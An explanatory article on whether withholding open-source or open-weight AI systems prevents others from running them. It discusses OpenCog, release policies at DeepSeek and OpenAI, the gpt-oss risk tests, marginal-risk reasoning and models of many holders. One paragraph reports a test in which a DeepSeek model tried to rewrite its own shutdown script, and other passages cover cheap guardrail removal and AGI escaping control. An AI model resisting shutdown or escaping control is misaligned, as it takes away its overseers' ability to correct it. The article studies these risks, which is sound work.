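# Open-source AI and whether withholding a risky system stops others from running it

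## What it means to withhold an open-source AI system

Open-source AI is artificial intelligence that its developers publish under a licence letting anyone run, change and redistribute it. Publishing a system shares both its benefits and the ability to run it. Developers who come to believe that their published system is unsafe can refuse to run it themselves, but they cannot stop others who have copies from running it. People have disputed for more than fifteen years whether such a refusal achieves anything and whether the developers should have published the system in the first place.

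The dispute began over projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. One of these was OpenCog, led by the researcher Ben Goertzel, which did its work in public. It started in 2008 from code that Goertzel's company, Novamente, had previously kept proprietary. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a project page from early 2009, lists two founding sponsors: Novamente, which contributed staff, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which contributed much of the money. The institute began paying one full-time engineer and one part-time developer in January 2008, and Google supported eleven students who wrote code for the project that summer. The stated goal was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI while building tools and protocols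 for its safety. By 2010, people on an internet forum were arguing over whether such a project should share its code. People now have the same argument about open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download. Some of them are nearly as capable as the best closed models, which their developers do not release.

### What a developer hands over

Running an AI system takes program code, whatever the system has learned, hardware, and people who can set it up. In most current models, the learned part consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into its architecture (the plan of the network), its weights and other parameters, and the inference code that turns an input into an output. OpenCog instead kept its knowledge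 in the AtomSpace, a shared store in the computer's memory. Separate reasoning and learning algorithms connected to a common scheduler and worked on that store.

How much a developer gives away depends on which of these parts it releases. Someone who receives only the code has the design but must still produce the learned part. For today's leading models, that is the expensive step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. Code probably matters more in a system like OpenCog, where much of the expected ability lay in the algorithms. Someone who receives the weights of a trained model avoids the cost of training it entirely, and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does.

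| What the developer publishes | What a recipient with hardware and skill can do | What the recipient still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | Run the program; train or teach a new system of the same design | The original system's weights or learned knowledge |
| Weights and inference code | Run the model, fine-tune it, pass it on | The training code and data, and so the means to rebuild the model from the start |
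| Weights, all code, and full information about the data | All of the above, and build a substantially equivalent system | Possibly some of the original data |

Only the last row can meet the Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to build something equivalent, but need not release all of it. Many models that the press calls open source don't meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and come with inference code but no training code. The difference matters to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but much less to who can run one, since weights and inference code are enough for that.

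A holder of a system is anyone who can launch it without asking its developer. Downloading a model is not always enough to make someone a holder, because the largest open-weight models need hardware and expertise that most people lack. Customers of a closed model are not holders. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home and do what they like with, while other companies control every exchange with it.

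### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one whose weights are already public, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call open-weight releases one-directional. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may then struggle to find a copy. A determined person can still get one from another site or from somebody who saved the files.

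Published code is just as hard to recall. Contributors to an open project usually keep full copies on their own machines, and any of them can start a fork, a separate version built from the published code. Notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* describe open source as letting anyone fork a system without further permission. A developer who wants to keep a veto over later use therefore cannot grant the freedom that an open-source licence is meant to give.

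The same difficulty applies to repairs. The developer of a closed model can fix a fault once, on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix, whereas holders of an open-weight model may go on running the old version after the developer publishes a corrected one. Some protections never reach the holders at all, because they are part of the service around the model and not the weights. In late November 2026 Concordia AI published a test of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active. This is one model under test conditions, but the gap is large, and a downloaded copy comes without the provider's guardrails.

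A government also cannot easily recall a model after its developer releases the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are public. This gives an undecided developer a reason to wait, since waiting keeps both choices open. But people who would have used the model go without it, and if another developer publishes an equivalent in the meantime, the delay may have achieved very little.

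### Release, launch and three ways of holding back

"Withholding" an AI system can mean deciding not to release it or deciding not to launch it. Releasing a system means making its code or weights available to others. Launching it means running it in a way that can affect the world, whoever does so. News reports also use "release" when a company opens a closed model to customers, but "general availability" is the better term for that because the company doesn't share the weights.

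A developer can release a system without launching it, or launch it without releasing it, as is now common. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* describes how a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and how an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These models were running although they were unreleased, and their work reached the public. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

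When a team has developed an AI system in public and declines to launch it at some dangerous point, as OpenCog's team might have had to do, it still controls its own machines and labour. It can stop adding to the official version and explain publicly why. But it has no control over existing copies, so anyone else who could launch the system still can. Working in public also leaves no natural point at which to withhold an improvement, because each one is released as soon as a contributor adds it to the shared code.

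A project can instead publish its earlier versions and withhold the last and riskiest one. DeepSeek adopted rules for doing this on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company will approve a model's hosted service and the publication of its weights separately. If a model is intended for download, the company will test it without the service's guardrails in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will then compare the model in each area with what others already offer. This comparison helps estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing systems and other sources already make possible.

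The company can release a model weaker than the best open-weight model once it passes the ordinary safety evaluations. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model but trails the leading closed models needs further analysis, stricter mitigations and an ethics committee's approval. For a model that matches the leading closed models, the company must also show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable.

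DeepSeek would keep control over a model that it withheld under these rules, and could shelve it or offer it as a service, if that passed its own review. But it could not control the models it had already published, most of them under the permissive MIT licence, and other developers could build on those towards the withheld one. How much the withholding achieved would depend on how far the withheld model was ahead of the published ones. The rules are also new and voluntary, and Liu notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

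A developer that never releases a model's weights keeps the most control over it. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such a developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. It can also delay a model before customers get access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

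This control has limits. Thieves might take the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Perfect security would not stop a rival from reaching the same capability through its own research. If the closed model is available as a service, rivals can also train a weaker model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

### Why one launch might be enough

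With most software, a single bad copy does limited damage, and other people have time to respond. The worry about OpenCog was that one copy might lead to irreversible damage. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) uses the term "proto-AGI" for systems that represent dramatic partial progress towards human-level AGI. Anyone with a copy of such a system could supply the further work, learning or computing power that might turn it into an AGI. If it then escaped human control with no clear way of regaining it, nobody would get a second attempt, even if every other holder had shown restraint.

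Goertzel and Pitt, who leaned towards open development, acknowledged the risk that terrorists or other malevolent groups might fork an open AGI project and build something terribly destructive. Someone well-meaning who misjudged the system's safety could do the same harm.

It is also hard to know when to stop publishing. Goertzel and Pitt believed that proto-AGI really differs from narrow AI, which handles only particular tasks, but they did not see how to test for the difference rigorously. They cited a workshop where a dozen AGI experts, meeting largely to devise such tests, reached no definitive conclusion. A team that publishes as it goes could therefore pass the dangerous point without noticing, and could not take back what it had published.

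It is less clear how far this worry applies to today's open-weight models. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their catalogue of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release makes it worse than proprietary release does. DeepSeek nevertheless tests for it before publishing weights. The shutdown result from Concordia AI, one of the two organisations behind the catalogue, gives some reason to do so, although an attempt to rewrite a script in a test falls far short of an escape.

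Some people think withholding an open-source system is pointless, because others already have it or will soon build an equivalent, and a developer who holds back only gives up influence over how the launch goes. Others think the system should never have been shared, because each additional party that has it might launch it too early. Defenders of open development reply that publishing the system brings in enough outside scrutiny and help to make it safer by the time anyone launches it.

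## The case that withholding stops no one

People who think withholding is pointless usually reason in three steps:

1. Other people already have the system, or will soon have its equal.
2. At least one of them will run it, whatever the developer decides.
3. A developer who holds back therefore changes only who runs it first.

The futility argument is that withholding a risky AI system doesn't stop others from running it. Some people who accept this also argue that a careful developer should launch first, because otherwise someone less careful will.

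The argument that withholding stops no one is easier to make when a team has published a system and then declines to launch it, because other people already have copies. If a company keeps a system closed, nobody else has it yet, and the argument works only if the system will leak or rivals will match it.

### Why others would have it anyway

In *Transparent AGI*, Goertzel (2016) answered people who were alarmed at the idea of giving AGI designs and code to the public by arguing that an AGI developed in secret would leak anyway. The argument concerns an AGI that combines many software components and takes years of gradual improvement. Employees would come and go over those years, and Goertzel thought big companies were not very good at keeping secrets for long, so the unfinished system was "bound to leak out". Goertzel doubted that a secret government laboratory would do better, given the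 number of spies and double agents.

Goertzel accepted that if AGI depended on one fairly simple trick that gave anyone who knew it a dramatic advantage, there would be a reasonable case for keeping it secret, provided one trusted the people who held it. Goertzel also conceded that any particular AGI system might be safer with a chosen group, depending on how well-meaning the group was, how many capable but malevolent or irresponsible people were around, how much computing power the system needed, and whether the rest of the world would start a fight over being shut out.

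Events since then support the leak argument only in part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites Meta's release of LLaMA 1 in March 2023 to show that a developer who shares weights with some people can hardly keep them from everyone else. But Meta had chosen to share those weights with outsiders. No theft of closed weights had been confirmed by December 2025, which counts against the argument, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Goertzel was also writing mainly about designs, which employees still know when they change jobs, but someone who leaves with only the ideas behind a current model still has to pay to train one.

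Other people argue that withholding a system is futile because rivals will build one anyway. In the forum dispute of 2010, one commenter wrote that machine intelligence would be a race whether or not the participants shared their code. According to another comment on the forum, inductive inference (predicting new data from past data) made up about 80% of the technical problem, and keeping it secret was a fantasy because every mobile device would use some version of it to predict input and compress data. The methods did spread widely, but few companies can afford to train a leading model with them, so fairly few rivals could make a developer's restraint futile at the frontier.

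A newer version of the argument concerns the power to cut off users of a closed model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a very dangerous path, because nobody can monitor a model or revoke access to it once its weights are public. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) replies that revocation is only a term in a company's contract with its customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. They can use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Moonshot, which are mostly outside the US government's control, or any of the two million open models on Hugging Face. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which had just signed an open letter against over-restricting open models.

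"Never" is probably too strong. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' security analyses indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations, and some of those groups were presumably using the companies' services. The figure of two million is also weak evidence about the frontier, since many of those models are small enough to run on a laptop. When a company cuts off a malicious customer, that customer has to fall back on the best open-weight model, which will be less capable as long as open-weight models trail closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they trail by less than a year.

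### The Thousand Brains project

The Thousand Brains project develops a brain-inspired learning system called Monty and publishes the code under the MIT licence. One of its stated reasons is that withholding the code would be futile. In *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay told a worried member of the project's forum that it was unrealistic to expect a powerful technology to stay under the control of one well-meaning organisation. Clay wrote that people who want to do harm will find ways to do so, and that trying to keep the technology from them would be a "hopeless battle". Clay also expected others to build such machines anyway, because the human brain already provides a blueprint. Most of the project's other reasons concern the scrutiny and defences that openness might bring.

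The forum member agreed that nobody could stop the technology from developing, but argued that the project's hopes of steering it would fail for the same reason. Even if open-source developers restrained themselves with elaborate guardrails, people outside the community would not, so the guardrails wouldn't matter.

This critic also suggested a compromise. The project could develop models for critical uses, prove that they work and publish the results, but distribute the models only once somebody else had built something similar and begun to profit from it. A developer following that rule would wait until withholding had become futile instead of guessing in advance that it would. The rule may come too late for Monty, because its code is public and needs little computing power, so other people could train the withheld models themselves. Clay thinks Monty is still far from any capability that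 would make this urgent.

### Whether someone will run it, and what a delay is worth

When anyone could run a dangerous system, whether someone does depends on how hard the dangerous step is and how many people want to take it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that after OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, people published hundreds of versions without the safety guardrails. Removing guardrails takes little expertise or money, so many people could do it and somebody was almost certain to. Turning a proto-AGI into an AGI and launching it would take far more work. The few people able to do that might share the developer's fears, especially if the developer had explained publicly why it stopped.

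How much withholding a system helps depends on how likely someone else is to launch it. Suppose a developer's launch would certainly end in disaster, and if the developer holds back, there is a 90% chance that someone else launches the same system with the same result. Holding back still prevents the disaster one time in ten. Now suppose the developer is more careful than the others, so its own launch would end in disaster only half the time. Launching first would then be better, but only if it also kept the others from launching. The argument that careful developers should go first depends on the assumption that it would, and it is hard to see how a developer could be confident of that when many others have the code.

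Holding back can also be worthwhile when someone else is certain to launch later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the most capable closed systems can act before similar cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If their developers had published the weights at once, defenders would have had no head start. A delay only helps if people use it, for instance to repair vulnerable software or finish safety work, so the argument that withholding is futile is stronger where nobody knows how to prepare.

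A team that publishes its code for years and then decides that launching would be too dangerous may be right that its refusal will stop nobody. But its own publishing made the refusal futile, so that futility cannot have been a reason to publish. To defend the original decision, the team would have to show that the code would have leaked anyway or that rivals would have matched it without help. Publishing also makes rivals more likely to succeed, since they can start from the published work.

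### Marginal risk

In company policies, the futility argument usually appears as the claim that a release would add little marginal risk because equally capable systems are already available. The argument assumes that others have an equivalent system, but anyone assessing marginal risk has to check whether they do.

Kapoor and colleagues set out a widely cited method for assessing the risk of misuse of open-weight models. An assessor first identifies the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. The assessor then describes the risk that exists without open-weight models and the existing defences against it. The next steps are to present evidence of the risk that open-weight models add and to estimate how easily people could defend against it. Finally, the assessor states the uncertainties and assumptions.

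The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found in early 2024 that the marginal risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models had made it much easier for non-experts to produce them and plausible defences seemed hard to build. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

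They do not offer the method as a complete basis for deciding on a release. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also explicitly excluded AI takeover scenarios, which were the main worry about proto-AGI projects.

It is also unclear what an assessor should compare a new model with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the baseline might be a world without current AI systems or a world with them, either including or excluding the company's own earlier models. If the baseline also counts systems that competitors are expected to release, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, which would help make that expectation true.

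OpenAI has written a limited form of this reasoning into its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the clause, under which OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, not merely expect it. Among other conditions, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. These conditions should slow a race to weaken safeguards, although OpenAI could be more protective than a very careless rival and still have weak safeguards.

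### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The first question is about absolute risk and the second is about marginal risk. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

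Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests, which they ran at OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often an unmodified model refused unsafe requests. This team instead made versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, and trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch.

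They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of biology, multiple choice | 1 point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
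| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

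The altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on the long answers but fell short of the 54% expert baseline for finding errors in protocols. Extra training barely improved its hacking. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional-level contests. That many attempts might be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

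Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold even after the additional training, and OpenAI then published the weights.

The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open-weight models, because the team did not give those models the same additional training. But it may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, since the team used fairly small training sets and simple tools. The margins of error on some tests were several points, about as large as some of the differences in the table. The team did not test for self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI's policy tracks, because they thought the model was far from High in that area. The results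 are therefore evidence about misuse by people, and provide very little about loss of control.

OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did so under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent, but not the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with other models, but not whether it fell below OpenAI's own limit. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and the review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed.

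Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss on "a moving target", using internal rules and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Those releases also support OpenAI's case, because people who wanted an open-weight model of that strength would have waited only a few weeks if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. But each release also raised the baseline developers would compare the next one against.

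### How small risks add up

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own. Suppose, hypothetically, that existing systems create a 1% yearly chance of some catastrophe, and that developers accept any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance reaches 1.1% after the first release, about 2.6% after the tenth and about 6.7% after the twentieth. All twenty pass because each developer measures the increase from the risk after earlier releases. If developers had measured from the original 1%, the second release would have failed.

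*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the example, developers could limit each release to an extra 0.1 percentage points. The total would grow more slowly, but it would still reach 3% after twenty releases, and the developers could not lower it by withdrawing the models.

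Defenders of the marginal test have several replies, one of which is that many releases add nothing. Tse and colleagues hold that a model's added risk is minimal if it repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and twenty such models would not produce the growth in the example. This is a good answer for models that trail the best open-weight ones, but not for a series of models that are each slightly better than the last, which is how developers usually make progress.

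Kapoor and colleagues point out that society can improve its defences as risks rise, sometimes with the help of the models themselves, so an assessor should not assume that the added risks accumulate. They also allow comparisons with baselines other than the present, so a developer could measure risk against a fixed earlier year and notice how much it has grown. Assessors have to check whether defences keep pace with each threat, and the paper's own example of sexual images shows that sometimes they do not.

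Others accept the objection but add a second test. Wallace and colleagues write that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open-weight models to High or Critical capability without any single release being a clear step up. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release, and to suspend any release that crosses a red line. They also recommend staged release, citing Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which selected security partners evaluated before access widened. Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

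An absolute limit can stop the growth, but the futility argument applies again. A company that stops at its limit removes only its own contribution to the total, while rivals with higher limits, or none, can keep publishing.

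## The case that wider access makes an unsafe launch more likely

In the forum dispute of 2010, another commenter called open-source AGI disastrously bad. Publishing the source code lets people check it for errors, but it also lets them launch the system. If the system is nearly ready, many parties, instead of just one, can decide whether the safety measures are good enough. Some may change the system's goals to suit themselves, and whoever is in the greatest hurry launches first. The commenter would have let trustworthy people study the code in a controlled place without taking copies, but thought even that was risky because news that somebody had an AGI would attract spies and attackers.

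According to this argument, each additional party that can run a risky system adds to the chance that someone launches it too early. Like the futility argument, it starts from the fact that anyone with the means can run published code, but the commenter concluded that the developers should not publish.

In 2010 Goertzel agreed with part of this argument, conceding that others might take early systems from open development and hastily build something dangerous with them. He continued to develop OpenCog in public.

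### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander turned the argument into a story in his blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He was responding to the founding of OpenAI, whose co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had just said that its work would be available to everyone. When an interviewer asked them whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman answered that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would restrain the occasional bad actor.

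Alexander thought carelessness was the greater danger. In the story, Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race and will test one for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about this and only wants to finish first, so he skips the tests and wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair because the best researchers would join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes the designs before the tests are complete, Dr. Amoral can download them and run them on a supercomputer, and how soon the AI is launched then depends on the most careless person in the world.

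The story depends on a hard takeoff, meaning a sudden jump from AI well below human ability to AI far above it, and on such an AI being difficult to control. Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made most sense if progress was slow and control was easy, since people would then mainly have to worry about who owned the AIs.

Alexander's essay gave an example of a hard takeoff in which an AI was as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. His main evidence for a hard takeoff was evolution, which took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. AI has so far improved much more gradually, over years. A sudden jump could still happen, but this history makes it harder to assume one.

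The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces an exchange of 2 January 2016 from the court case between Musk and Altman. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that the essay was concerned with a hard takeoff. He argued that if one occurred, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should start being less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) later quoted part of the exchange as evidence that Musk understood that the company's mission did not require it to open-source AGI.

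Sutskever still thought that sharing everything was right in the short term and possibly the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. A developer following that plan has to recognise when to stop, and Goertzel and Pitt could not say how to recognise that point for proto-AGI. Anything the developer publishes before stopping also helps an unscrupulous builder.

Alexander has since become neutral about open-weight models. Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, explains that people who objected to OpenAI's original plan had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to act as a leading AI laboratory. Alexander thinks people who download today's weights can use the model but cannot improve on it. This is slightly overstated, because they can fine-tune the model, but few could afford to train its successor.

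In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Anthony Aguirre applies the argument to companies that promise to release an AGI. He cites Mark Zuckerberg's statement in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and a similar statement from DeepSeek representatives. Aguirre argues that a released AGI would soon lose its guardrails, because the kind of training that instils them can also remove them. Removing them from Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees. He compares a released AGI to an invasive species, which is extremely hard to eradicate once established.

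The $200 figure is little evidence about whether an AGI would behave like an invasive species. Aguirre also points out that an AGI could spread by being stolen or by copying itself out of the laboratory, just as it could by being released, and therefore concludes that nobody should build one until they can definitely keep it under control. This goes further than asking developers not to publish.

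### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of launching a system unsafely. For n holders who each have a chance p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below shows what happens if one holder firmly refuses to launch.

| Holders | Chance of at least one unsafe launch | Chance if one holder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
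| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 92% |

When fifty developers hold a system, one developer's refusal to launch it lowers the chance of an unsafe launch by less than half a percentage point, whereas a sole holder's refusal removes the risk entirely. The argument that refusing is futile is therefore nearly right for a developer who has already published the system. But if that developer had kept the system to itself, the chance of an unsafe launch would have been 5% instead of 92%, even without a promise not to launch.

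Publishing a system can make an unsafe launch more likely even when rivals already have equivalent ones. Suppose that five companies each have a closed system and an independent 5% chance of launching it unsafely, so the chance of at least one unsafe launch is 23%. If one company publishes its system and 45 more parties with the same 5% chance become able to run it, the chance rises to 92%. Even if each holder were much more careful, with only a 1% chance, a hundred holders would have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe launch.

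Over a long enough period, somebody may be almost certain to launch, and the number of holders then mainly affects how soon that happens. Suppose each holder launches at a random time, at a constant rate of 1% per month. The average wait for the first launch is 100 months with one holder but 5 months with twenty. If one of the twenty abstains, the average wait rises by roughly eight days, to about 5.3 months. Keeping the system from the other nineteen would have added 95 months to the average wait.

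If the necessary safety work takes two years, a sole holder has a 79% chance of finishing it before launching. With twenty holders, the chance that nobody launches during those two years is 0.8%, and it rises only to 1% if one of them abstains.

In this example, the first few additional holders shorten the average wait for an unsafe launch the most. Going from one holder to two cuts it from 100 months to 50, while going from nineteen to twenty cuts it by only about eight days. A developer should therefore take the decision to share a system with even one outside team seriously, though it sounds harmless compared with publishing the system online. If dozens of capable parties already have the system, passing it to one more makes little difference.

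### When every holder means well

This can happen even if none of the holders is malicious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how a group of well-meaning people can do something harmful too often. When any one of several parties can act alone, the party with the most optimistic judgement decides for all of them. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

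One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" models an action that any one of several parties can take alone. The action has a true value for the common good, which nobody knows. Each party estimates this value with a random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose several parties hold an AI system whose launch has a true value of −1, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A holder then launches by mistake only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With five holders, the chance that at least one launches is about 58%.

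The same formula gives the chances for launches that are worse still:

| Holders | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 3% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 68% | 7% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst when a launch would be harmful but a reasonable person could misread the evidence. If nearly everyone can see that a launch would be harmful, even fifty well-meaning holders will probably all refrain. The argument that more holders make an unsafe launch more likely therefore depends partly on how obvious the danger would be. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so some holders of a risky system could easily think it was safe.

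More holders also make a good launch more likely. If the launch's true value is +1, a single holder wrongly decides against it 16% of the time, while five holders almost never all do. But a holder who wrongly refrains can reconsider next month, while a launch that has escaped control can't be undone.

Holders who know about the curse can correct for it by being more cautious. Each should ask what the launch is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, since its own decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a party acts on it, assuming that the true values of possible actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A party that alone can act can do so on any positive estimate. If two parties could act, each should do so only on an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, only on one above 1.

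This correction works well in the model. With four holders and a true value of −1, the higher standard reduces the chance of a launch from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, somebody still launches 94% of the time. But for it to work, all the holders have to apply the standard and know roughly how many others there are. An open-source licence makes both difficult, since anyone can take a copy without telling the developer.

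The unilateralist's curse can also affect the decision to publish. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine then pieced it together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Similarly, if several AI developers have equivalent systems, the one most optimistic about openness can release its own and give everyone access. A developer's refusal to publish therefore does most to limit access when no other developer has an equivalent system.

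### How competition makes holders less careful

In the examples so far, each holder's caution doesn't depend on how many others there are. Competition could change that, because a holder who expects someone else to launch soon has a reason to skip tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

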